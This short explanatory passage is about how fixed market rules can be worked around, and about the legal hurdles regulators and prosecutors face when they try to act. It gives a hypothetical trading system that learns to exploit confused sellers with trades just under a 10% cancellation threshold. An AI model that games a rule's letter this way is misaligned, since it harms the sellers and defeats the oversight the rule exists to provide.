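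People, and systems trained for profit, can also work around fixed limits. If a market cancels every evening trade that is 10% or more from the reference price, a trading system may learn to exploit confused sellers with trades 9.9% away, which would remain valid. A regulator would need a broader rule against misleading or unfair trading to act against the pattern, and a prosecutor seeking severe punishment would usually have to show that somebody knew what the system was doing and chose to let it continue.
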